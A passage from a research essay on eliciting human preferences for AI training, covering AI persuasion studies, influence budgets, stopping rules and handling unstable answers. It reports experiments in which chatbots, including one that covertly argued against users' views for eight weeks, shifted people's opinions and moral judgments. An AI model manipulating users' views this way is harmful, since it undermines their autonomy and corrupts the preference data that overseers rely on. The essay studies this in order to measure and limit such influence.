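Whether drift is a practical worry depends on how easily conversation changes people's answers. Recent experiments have measured this, mostly with AI systems told to persuade.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in online studies rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. AI changed their ratings more than champion debaters or professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which seems to explain much of its advantage, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

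The researchers also limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds. It then made about 12 claims per conversation and was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against the AI, moving people by almost 10 points instead of about 14. This partly answers Armstrong's doubt about limits on method, because anyone can define a cap on message length. But most of the effect remained under the cap, and 10 points is easily enough to change the answer to a close question.

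An interviewer collecting preferences isn't supposed to persuade anyone. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied that situation more directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 Americans to write advice about three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner likes where they live now. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them reason without recommending an action or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

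Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values after each dilemma. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to an AI shifted toward personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. How much they liked or trusted the AI didn't predict how much they shifted. After the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

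All three comparisons relied on the same 50 readers, so an unusual change in that group could have produced the same apparent shift for every AI. But if the finding holds up, a developer who records preferences at the end of a helpful, neutral conversation will also record a temporary shift in them.

The effects are much smaller when an AI has to wait for a topic to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first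 group and 21 in the second.

Four in ten people in the eight-week group never saw the topic mentioned, which helps explain the small effect. The result is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but less so about preference elicitation, where the interviewer chooses the topic and the person has agreed to discuss it. In a side experiment closer to an interview, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favorably or evenhandedly. The favorable version shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations more than the evenhanded one, and a difference of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

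### How long the shift lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, followed people for one month and found that 36–42% of the immediate effect remained. In that study, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same AI, so a researcher who has to convey arguments could reduce the influence by presenting them in writing rather than in conversation.

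Shifts in moral judgments may last at least as long. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and four with a neutral chatbot. After the persuasive chats, high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. People found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they may not have noticed which one was trying to persuade them.

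This design makes the chatbot's influence hard to separate from chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them, because part of what made them extreme was chance. The average for the neutral conversations stayed flat, but it mixed high and low ratings, whose movements could have canceled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The clearest comparison would be with acts that started equally high or low and that people discussed with the neutral chatbot.

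The usual retest gap of one or two weeks may be too short for a conversation's influence to fade. A person could give the same answers two weeks after an interview because the interview changed their mind and the change hasn't worn off. It would be safer to also record answers before the interview, and to ask again after several months if the decision is important.

### Limiting influence that nobody can remove

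Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". Even asking a question influences people, because any wording or layout draws attention to some things and away from others. They want developers to measure this influence and keep it within limits, which matters more when an AI can earn a better score by changing what its users want.

Their limit compares a person's preferences with a baseline, meaning the preferences the person would have developed under some reference condition:

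$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time *t*, $\pi$ is how the AI behaves, $\pi_0$ is the baseline, and *d* measures the distance between the two expected results. *B* is a budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the gap at any one time. The baseline depends on the setting. It might be as little intervention as possible, or, for an AI that teaches, what a human tutor would do.

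This differs from Armstrong's penalty. If Nadia's brother needs a transplant and she changes her mind about waiting lists, her view has moved from its starting point, but it would have moved without the AI too, so the AI had no influence when measured against the baseline. Lasting influence also uses more of the budget. A gap of 2 points that persists for ten sessions uses 20 points, while one that disappears after one session uses 2.

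The formula can miss an AI's influence because it compares averages. If an AI were equally likely to push Nadia 5 points toward younger patients or 5 points toward older ones, her expected preference would stay the same and the AI would use none of the budget. Comparing the whole range of possible results would reveal this influence.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Researchers also can't observe that baseline for someone they have interviewed, such as Nadia, so they have to estimate it from similar people.

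### Comparing people who took different routes

If people's final answers reflect their own views, the answers shouldn't depend much on who questioned them or which argument they heard first. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested looking for coherence among all the ways an AI could ask the relevant questions. A researcher can't try them all, but can question comparable people in several of these ways and compare their final answers.

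The closest existing example is Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with an AI system that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. The two groups started with almost identical leanings. After the conversations, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much weight they gave to rules, and by 0.53 two weeks later. The gaps in how much weight they gave to consequences were 0.98 and 0.73.

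The figures for rules can also be expressed as a comparison between two people, one picked at random from each group. If leanings follow a bell curve, the person who talked to the rule-based AI would care more about rules than the other person about 74% of the time right after the conversation, and about 65% of the time two weeks later. Without any influence, it would be 50%. Everyone judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting difference may come from people remembering their earlier answers. New dilemmas would better show whether people's outlook had changed.

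Lyu and colleagues built their two systems to disagree, but ordinary AI interviewers may all lean the same way, and comparing them would not reveal a shared lean. The three AI systems in the study by Rahman and colleagues moved people in much the same direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found no reliable difference in how six AI systems changed people's views. Its 4,088 American participants each discussed either policy proposals or an unrelated topic with one of the systems. At least one route should therefore use a human interviewer or no interviewer.

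Hewitt and colleagues also compared the AI conversations with earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. Average opinion tended to move in similar directions, but the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it about the same. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023 with different people, so the type of discussion may not explain the whole difference. Still, two kinds of discussion can change average opinion in similar ways but leave individuals with different views, so researchers should compare people who started with the same answer, as well as whole groups.

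For the kidney survey, one group could discuss survival figures with an AI and then read patients' stories. A second could do the same in the opposite order, and a third could read all the material in a booklet. Everyone would judge the same pairs of patients beforehand, right afterward and three months later. All three groups would have seen the same facts by the end, so missing information couldn't explain a difference between them.

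The groups need to be large. Suppose about 60% of people choose the younger patient in some pair. With 100 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the groups finish 5 points apart, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points in the same direction to 9 in the other. A study of that size could detect a strong influence, but it couldn't show that the route makes no difference. With 1,200 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 2 points. The researcher should decide in advance how big a difference would matter.

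If two groups reach different answers, the researcher can take each group through the other's line of questioning. If they then agree, one line of questioning probably included something the other lacked, such as a question that only the AI thought to raise. If they still disagree, people may be holding on to whatever they heard first, and the developer shouldn't treat either set of answers as settled.

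A developer can check a single annotator by varying the order of the arguments across issues. On 20 randomly chosen issues, the annotator hears the argument for option A last, and on another 20 hears it first. If the annotator chooses A on 15 of the first set and 9 of the second, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15. This suggests that the order affected the annotator's choices, but the test is worth repeating. The issues should be largely unrelated, because an argument about one kidney case could easily affect the annotator's choice in the next.

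Different ways of questioning people can give identical results and still mislead if they all leave out the same option. Annotators who have only seen long answers may agree about them no matter who asks or in what order, so at least one way of questioning should include an option they no longer expect, such as a short answer.

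## Setting a rule for when to stop asking

Repeating questions, rewording them, reopening conflicts and comparing interviewers all take people's time, and each could continue indefinitely. A developer needs a stopping rule, which is a condition, fixed in advance, for when to stop asking and use the answers. Under most published rules, questioning stops once a model's uncertainty about a person's preferences is low enough. But that uncertainty can be low while the person is still wavering, so a developer has to combine these rules with the earlier checks.

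### Counting questions or measuring precision

The simplest rule is to stop after *N* questions. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, *N* was 28 for everyone. A fixed number makes the budget predictable, and people know how long they will be answering. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also fix the number in *Preference Construction*, to avoid tiring people, and concentrate on choosing the questions that will be most useful over all the remaining rounds.

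But some people need more questions than others. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) had 26 people compare possible results of a heart transplant policy, such as more years of life per donated heart or more transplants for disadvantaged patients. Each person answered questions until the procedure had estimated their weights on these results to within a set tolerance. This took 40 questions on average, but only 17 for one person and 74 for another. Asking everyone 40 questions would have given the first person 23 more than necessary and stopped 34 short for the second.

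Adaptive tests, which choose each question using the answers so far, usually stop when the estimate is precise enough. Each answer adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the Fisher information, so a common rule is to stop when

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}} < 0.30$$

where *τ* is the precision of the model's starting guess. If people's true scores have a variance of 1, then *τ* is 1, and the formula in Stanford's slides gives a reliability of 1 − 0.30², or 0.91. Reaching that level takes 41 questions if each one is evenly balanced. Test designers get there sooner by using questions that separate people more sharply.

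### Asking only while an answer is worth its cost

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn how a user wants them to move. They score each possible question *Q* by its information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the user's weights *ω* from one more answer *q*:

$$I(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

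*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the user would be, averaged over the weights they might have.

Suppose a robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. The model can't predict the answer, so the first term is 1 bit. But the user can't tell the two speeds apart, so the second term is also close to 1 bit and the gain is almost zero. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would give this question a high score. In tests with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot, users found questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by an older method.

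Each question also has a cost *c*(*Q*), such as the time it takes to answer. The rule is to stop when no question is worth its cost:

$$\max_Q \big[I(Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0$$

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for AI assistants, in which users benefit from output that matches their preferences but lose something with every question they answer.

It is hard to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this value on 100 simulated users so that questioning would end roughly when the learned weights stopped getting closer to the true ones, which they knew because they had made them up. In tests on other simulated users, the rule stopped at nearly the best time, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same for a later version. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so a developer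 would have to set the value some other way.

### Eight questions out of 131

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, avoid the problem by comparing each question with the first one. Their system uses a few survey answers to build a profile of a person's values, then uses the profile to steer a language model toward that person's views. It chooses the question expected to reveal the most about the person's answers to other questions. It stops when

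$$\max_Q I_t(Q) < \varepsilon \, \max_Q I_0(Q)$$

meaning that the best remaining question has less than a fraction *ε* of the information gain that the best question had at the start. The researchers chose *ε* using a separate group of respondents.

They tested the rule on 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about religion, politics, trust and similar topics. On average, the system used 8.1 of 131 questions, or 6%, and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that came from using all of a person's answers. A standard adaptive test with the 0.30 rule stopped after 6.7 questions and kept only 31%. It estimated precisely where each person stood on a single scale, but that scale didn't predict much else.

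The 94% is a share of a small gain. With its best threshold, the adaptive test kept 42% of the improvement and was 1.65 percentage points less accurate than VISTA. The other 58% was therefore worth 1.65 points, and the whole improvement only about 3. Eight questions may be enough to recover those 3 points, but they leave a great deal about a person unknown.

The results also depended on the survey. On PrimeX, a set of questions about medicine, science and people's beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the questions and kept 62.5% of the improvement. The adaptive test's typical standard error never fell below 0.61, so a developer using the 0.30 rule would have asked every question.

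### Asking until no mistake could be large

A developer doesn't need to know everything about a person's preferences to make a good decision for them. Boutilier, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that some parts of a person's preferences affect the decision more than others, and treats questioning as a balance between effort and the quality of the decision. Boutilier and others developed a rule based on regret, which is how much worse an option is than the best one available. *RIGA* (2023) gives the definitions. If *Ω* is the set of weights still consistent with the person's answers, the rule is to stop when

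$$\min_{x}\ \max_{x'}\ \max_{\omega \in \Omega}\ \big[u_\omega(x') - u_\omega(x)\big] \le \delta$$

For each option *x*, we find the alternative *x′* and the weights *ω* that would make choosing *x* look worst. We then pick the option whose worst case is least bad, and stop asking if that worst case is no larger than *δ*.

Suppose Nadia is comparing two transplant policies. Policy A scores 10 for survival and 2 for fairness, and policy B scores 6 and 7. Her answers so far show that she gives survival between 40% and 70% of the weight. At 40%, B is better by 1.4 points, and at 70%, A is better by 1.3. B is the safer recommendation because its worst-case regret is 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 for A. If the limit on regret is 0.5, she needs another question. Suppose her next answer shows that survival has at most 60% of the weight. B's worst-case regret is now 0.4, which is within the limit,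 so the questions end even though her weight on survival could still be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) also allows the questions to end when they become too burdensome. Computing the worst case can be slow, but *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that one way of choosing questions needs it only to decide when to stop, so computing it after every few questions would be enough.

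This is the only one of these rules whose limit is on the harm from a wrong decision, which makes it attractive when the stakes are high. Its weakness for AI training is that the bound applies only to the options considered. If someone proposes a policy C that scores 0 for survival and 12 for fairness, C could be better than B by 0.6. That is over the limit, so Nadia has to answer more questions. Zilberstein and colleagues note that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another, and an AI will face options that nobody listed during training.

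The other weakness is that one mistaken answer can rule out the person's true weights. If Nadia gives survival 70% of the weight but misreads the last question, choosing B loses her 1.3 points, over three times the supposed maximum. Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating weights that conflict with an answer as less likely instead of impossible.

### A certain model of an uncertain person

All of these models treat a person's weights as fixed during the questioning. Two people who give the same eight answers to VISTA's questions get the same profile and stop at the same point, even if one of them would answer differently a week later. Xu and colleagues scored their predictions against other answers from the same survey, so their 94% doesn't measure stability over time either.

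We can estimate how much this matters by allowing people's views to change. If the variance of people's views is 1 and the correlation between this week's views and next week's is *s*, then a standard error of SE today becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{next week}} = \sqrt{s^2\,\text{SE}^2 + 1 - s^2}$$

If *s* = 0.8 and today's standard error is 0.30, next week's is about 0.65. Even if the developer kept asking until today's error was zero, next week's would still be 0.60, so more questions in the same session hardly help. The developer needs answers from another day to estimate *s* and to find out which people have changed.

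Even a short delay can reveal a problem. After their procedure stopped, Zilberstein and colleagues gave each participant ten more comparisons, chosen at random. The learned weights predicted only 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those where the participant said the options were too close to call.

Their procedure guarantees weights within 0.05 of the true ones if people have fixed weights and answer without error. If both conditions held, the geometry of the problem implies that every new answer would match the model to within about 0.07. But 8.8% of answers didn't match even with a margin of 0.1, so some participants must have made mistakes, changed their minds or used a rule that fixed weights can't describe. When Zilberstein and colleagues added large random errors to the answers in simulations, the final error reached as much as 0.35, seven times the target.

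A language model that conducts the interview can also be wrong about its own certainty. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, had one language model guess an animal by questioning another. The guesser's uncertainty should have fallen with each answer, but the estimate based on its own probabilities stayed about the same. A developer couldn't use that estimate to decide when to stop asking.

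Chan and colleagues corrected the problem by measuring uncertainty differently. They used examples with known answers to work out how many animals the model had to list for the right one to be included about 90% of the time. The list should get shorter as the model learns more. With free-text answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 83%, and the number of questions stayed about the same.

Preferences have no answer key, but a developer could check them against answers from a later session. The developer could then set Xu and colleagues' fraction *ε* to the value that best predicts what people say two weeks later.

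### Choosing questions for someone who changes

Most of these methods use active learning, which means they choose each question based on earlier answers. If the person's preferences change, those earlier answers can lead to poor questions. In their 2024 paper, Keswani and colleagues simulated people who judged up to 50 pairs of patients and changed their preferences once along the way. Some began to rely on a single fact, some began to consider more facts, and some switched to entirely new weights.

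With five facts per patient, the better of two active methods recovered well after people's preferences changed. When people narrowed their focus to their most important fact after ten questions, that method outperformed randomly chosen questions again within ten more. With ten facts and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Complete switches in preferences were the hardest to recover from.

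The better active method's advantage also depended on the type of noise. It persisted when people had fixed weights but made errors on close calls, and almost disappeared when their weights varied randomly from question to question. A developer who sees only inconsistent answers can't easily tell which type of noise caused them.

Active learning also lost much of its advantage when people used rules that the model couldn't represent. For example, Nadia looks at age only if the gap is more than 25 years. A model with one fixed weight for age and one for drinking could fit both weights with very little uncertainty and still be wrong about how she decides.

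Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding a person's first answers or giving recent ones more weight. This helps when the person is still learning the task, but not when they are getting tired. Mixing in some randomly chosen questions is safer. If the model predicts recent answers to these questions less accurately than earlier ones, the developer has a reason to keep asking, regardless of the standard error.

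### When the next answer is worth nothing but the next two are not

Several of these rules consider only the value of the next answer, which can be a mistake when that value comes from making a better decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that Nadia prefers option A to option B. Choosing the wrong option means a loss of 100, and each answer she gives is right 80% of the time. If the developer picks A without asking, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100, or 20.

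One more answer doesn't reduce that loss. If Nadia says A, the developer picks A as before. If she says B, the evidence is balanced at 50-50, and the developer might as well still pick A. As *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains, information that doesn't affect a choice has no practical value.

With two more answers, she might say B both times. The probability of that is

$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16$$

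and in 0.128 of the 0.16, B is the right choice. Switching to B cuts the expected loss from 12.8 to 3.2, so the two answers are worth 9.6 together.

If each question costs 3, a developer who looks only one question ahead stops, because the next question has a value of 0 on its own. A better plan is to ask once and then ask again only if she says B, which happens 32% of the time. The expected cost is 3 + 0.32 × 3, or 3.96, for a benefit of 9.6. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* describes the general problem that the value of information doesn't always shrink with each new piece.

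Measuring information in bits works better, because Nadia's first answer provides 0.18 bits even though it can't change the decision. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a developer should stop as soon as no single question would provide enough information to justify asking it. Their proof relies on the fact that, on average, an answer is no more informative after other answers than before them.

Their proof treats the list of questions as fixed in advance, though, and it can fail when the next question depends on the last answer. Suppose a person decides by either age or drinking, and the two are equally likely. Asking which one they use gains 1 bit, but the question is worth asking only if it gains more than 1.05. A follow-up about age is equally likely to get a yes or a no if the person decides by age, but always gets a yes otherwise. Asked alone, it gains 0.81 bits and would need to gain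 more than 0.9. The same numbers apply to a follow-up about drinking, so no question is worth asking alone. But a developer who asks the first question and then the right follow-up gains 2 bits, which is more than the 1.95 needed for the pair.

One remedy is to calculate the value of two or three answers together before deciding to stop. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If Nadia remembers her first answer and repeats it, the second adds no information.

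### Two matching answers in a row

A tempting rule is to keep repeating a question until someone gives the same answer twice in a row. It sounds like a test of stability, but someone who tosses a coin each time will soon pass it. They fail only if every answer differs from the one before, so the chance of passing within *n* askings is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

The longer the developer is willing to keep asking, the more likely a person with no preference is to pass. The chance is 50% after two askings, 75% after three, 87.5% after four and 99.8% after ten.

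The problem is that the developer checks after every answer and stops at the first good result. If the rule instead requires four answers and accepts them only if they all match, the coin tosser passes 12.5% of the time, while someone who picks their favorite 95% of the time passes 81% of the time. The developer therefore has to fix the number of answers before the first one comes in.

### A rule that combines the checks

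The following rule combines methods that researchers have tested separately, but it is not a published procedure. It applies to one person's answer to one question. For a large dataset, the developer would use it on a sample of each type of question, including some close calls, and apply the results to the rest of that type.

1. Before asking anything, write down how many final answers to collect, how many must match, and what will happen to questions that fail.
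2. Ask the question in two equivalent forms, and repeat both at least a week later.
3. Show the person any conflicts among the answers, mixed with some consistent pairs, and let them keep or change each answer. Record the choice they settle on.
4. After another wait, collect the final answers over several sessions, with about half in each form and no reminder of the earlier choice.
5. Use the reconsidered choice as a label only if enough of the final answers match it.

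Someone who leaves a conflict in place at step 3 has no single choice to test, so the developer holds the question back.

The required number of matches rises with the stakes. The percentages below show how often a person would pass, assuming that every answer, including the reconsidered one, is independent:

| Stakes | Final answers that must match | Tosses a coin | Picks favorite 80% of the time | Picks favorite 95% of the time |
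|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a chatbot's tone | 3 of 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 81% |
| Medium, such as advice about money | 6 of 7 | 6.3% | 46% | 91% |
| High, such as kidney allocation | 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 30% | 87% |

In the mixed case from the retest of AI answers, 64% of the labels were coin tosses. Keeping only the labels that pass lowers that share to 18% at the low level, 10% at the medium level and 2% at the high level.

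The developer can use these shares to choose a level. If a bad label does five times as much harm as leaving the question out, labels are worth using as long as fewer than one in five are bad, so the low level is enough. If a bad label does 20 times as much harm, fewer than one in 20 can be bad, so the developer needs the high level. These shares will differ in another dataset, so the developer should estimate the mixture from a pilot study with about ten repeats per question.

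Writing the rule down first also prevents repeat attempts after a failure. With three attempts at the low level instead of one, a coin tosser's chance of passing rises from 12.5% to 33%.

At the high level, each question takes four answers before the reconsidered choice and ten after it. Boerstler and colleagues requested 600 answers from each person, and most recruits didn't finish. Even 600 answers would cover only about 40 questions, so a developer can use the high level only for cases that matter a great deal or that represent many others.

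A label that passes shows what the person prefers in that one case. To predict other cases, the developer still needs one of the certainty rules, preferably regret if the options are known and information gain otherwise. The developer can stop asking when the sampled answers have passed and the model meets the certainty rule. If the budget runs out first, the developer should treat the remaining questions as failures rather than lower the threshold.

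Published support for the numbers is uneven:

| Threshold | Support |
|---|---|
| One to two weeks between repeats | Common practice in psychology, and a recommendation by Ghafouri and colleagues |
| 80–90% stability is enough when little is at stake | A judgment by Boerstler and colleagues |
| Standard error below 0.30 | A textbook value for adaptive tests, which assume a fixed trait |
| Stopping at a fraction *ε* of the first question's gain | Xu and colleagues tested it, but only on answers from the same survey |
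| A wait of several months after a persuasive conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect had gone after five to ten months |
| One round of reconsideration | None, and Benjamin and colleagues found that even eight rounds weren't enough for convergence |
| 3 of 3, 6 of 7 and 9 of 10 matches | None beyond the arithmetic above |

A developer could test the last row by running the rule on 100 questions, waiting six months, and asking all 100 again. If people repeat their earlier choice on 95% of the questions that passed the rule and 65% of those that failed, the rule is separating settled preferences from unsettled ones. If the two rates are about the same, the developer wasted money on the extra answers.

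## What to do when preferences keep shifting

Some questions will never satisfy any stopping rule because the person keeps changing their answer. A developer can then collect more answers, favor the latest ones, take the situation into account, accept that the person has no preference, or plan to ask again next year. Each option suits a different cause of the changing answers, and choosing the wrong one can make the training data worse.

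### Ten answers, read three ways

Suppose Nadia judges the same two patients once a week for ten weeks. She picks patient A for the first six weeks and patient B for the last four.

| Reading | What the developer does | Predicted chance of A next time | Score gap in A's favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Counts all ten answers equally | 60% | 0.41 |
| Change of mind | Counts each answer 20% less than the one after it | 34% | −0.67 |
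| Indecision | Records that she has no preference | No prediction | None |

The same ten answers can train an AI to favor A, B, or neither. The total alone doesn't help much, because ten coin tosses split 6–4 or closer about 66% of the time.

The order of Nadia's answers is more informative. Six A's and four B's can appear in 210 orders, only two of which have a single switch. If her answers were independent and her chance of picking A never changed, a single-switch order would turn up about 1% of the time, so this one is evidence against both noise and coin-tossing. But a developer who searched 1,000 pairs with a 6–4 split would find about ten such sequences by luck, so it's worth collecting a few new answers from Nadia before deciding that she changed her mind.

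Something other than her view may also have changed in week seven, such as the layout of the page. The developer can bring back the old layout and ask her again. If she chooses A again, the layout probably caused the change.

### Averaging out mistakes

If the inconsistency is random error, collecting more answers will average it out. Someone who picks their favorite 80% of the time will pick it at least three times out of five 94% of the time. Close calls need many more answers. If someone picks A 60% of the time, it takes about 100 answers for the difference from a coin toss to reach two standard errors.

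Noise-robust training is cheaper because it corrects for errors without collecting more answers. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that some fraction *ε* of the labels, less than half, are flipped at random. A simple calculation shows the principle. If the true share of answers for A is *q*, then

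$$\text{recorded share} = q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{\text{recorded share} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Nadia's observed 60% corresponds to a true share of 67% if the error rate is 20%, and 100% if the error rate is 40%. The developer therefore needs to estimate the error rate separately, by repeating questions that are about as hard.

Noise makes the data less useful, even with the correction. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*ε*) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so keeping the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a 20% noise rate as with no noise, and 25 times as many at 40%. Their method handled noise better than ordinary DPO on film reviews and on a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*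 (2025) proposes a later method that allows for uncertainty about how strongly people prefer one answer and is meant to avoid making the model too cautious.

These methods can't correct errors that are all in the same direction, such as those caused by a misleading question. And if Nadia has changed her mind, a developer using them would treat her four B's as slips and train the AI on a view she no longer holds.

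### Waiting, or favoring recent answers

Someone new to a task may need practice before they know what they prefer. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving such people more cases and training the AI on the preferences they eventually form. Waiting works if the person is learning and the learning eventually ends, but not if they are wavering between two patients they find equally deserving.

A developer who can't wait could give recent answers more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the training penalty for an answer given at time *t* by

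$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where *T* is the present and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. For Nadia, *T* is week 11, so her latest answer has a weight of 1 and the one before it a weight of *γ*. The table used a *γ* of 0.8. With 0.95, her older answers would still win, giving A a 54% chance. The prediction switches from A to B at about 0.92, so a developer who picks *γ* arbitrarily is in effect choosing Nadia's preference for her.

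Son and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 2 chatbot, using comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labeled the comparisons up to a certain step, and another labeled the rest. When the switch was late and reversed most of the labels, the weighted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the standard methods at predicting the new preferences. With a switch at step 81, only a fifth of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but a *γ* of 0.95 gives them about 65% of the weight. When labels never changed, the weighted method did as well as ordinary DPO.

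The researchers simulated all the preference changes in these tests. In one set, they calculated *γ* from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Their mathematical guarantee also requires a known limit on how far preferences can move and enough data from every period.

If the person's view hasn't changed, favoring recent answers wastes data. With a *γ* of 0.8, the weighted average can never be more precise than an ordinary average of nine answers, however many the developer collects. Favoring recent answers does more harm if the person is getting tired, because the most careless answers then count most. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend reweighting for legitimate changes of view and noise-robust training for random changes.

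### When the answer depends on the situation

An annotator may want short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk. Averaging these preferences would produce medium-length answers that suit neither situation. The developer should record the situation with each choice, so the model can learn to score answers differently in each situation.

This assumes that the developer knows which features of the situation matter, and that the person would agree they should matter. If a person favors whichever answer comes first, for example, a model that includes position will predict their choices better without learning anything about what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend addressing this kind of instability by improving how the developer asks.

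Each added feature also splits the data into smaller groups. Ten answers spread over five situations leave two per situation, which is too few to show anything. In Nadia's case, if every A came from the old layout and every B from the new one, the developer couldn't tell whether the layout or the passage of time explained the change.

Even an AI that has the right information may follow a preference when it doesn't apply. *PairPref* gave eight AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a user's preference and two situations, only one of which called for following it. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee, but the credit on their wristband covers only coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. When the models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations properly in only 3.6–18.3% of pairs and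 relied on the preference in both in 71–92%. They did better when choosing from four ready-made replies. Another AI graded the written answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a developer should still test whether a model sets a preference aside when it doesn't apply.

### Recording that someone is undecided

Most surveys for AI training make people choose, even when they have no preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can toss a coin instead. They asked each participant 15 questions about kidney patients. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient every time. Another group of 62 could also toss a coin, which they did for 275 of their 930 answers.

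If undecided people simply choose at random when forced, then splitting the coin tosses evenly between the patients should reproduce the forced answers. It didn't:

| Treatment | Share of votes for the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| People had to choose | 16.6% |
| People could toss a coin, tosses left out | 11.3% |
| People could toss a coin, tosses split evenly | 22.7% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would have tossed a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. This means that many of them leaned toward one patient.

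A person can lean toward one patient without thinking that this preference should decide who gets the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin toss when that was an option. Suppose 90% pick the lighter drinker when forced. The Bradley-Terry model would then give a score gap of 2.2 between the two patients. In the study by Freedman and colleagues, the gap between a healthy patient and one with skin cancer in remission was smaller, at 1.44. The AI would treat one drink a week as a major consideration because the survey didn't let people say that it was a minor one.

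A model can include indecision as a third possible answer. In one version, people tend to toss a coin when the difference in value between the patients, *d*, is small:

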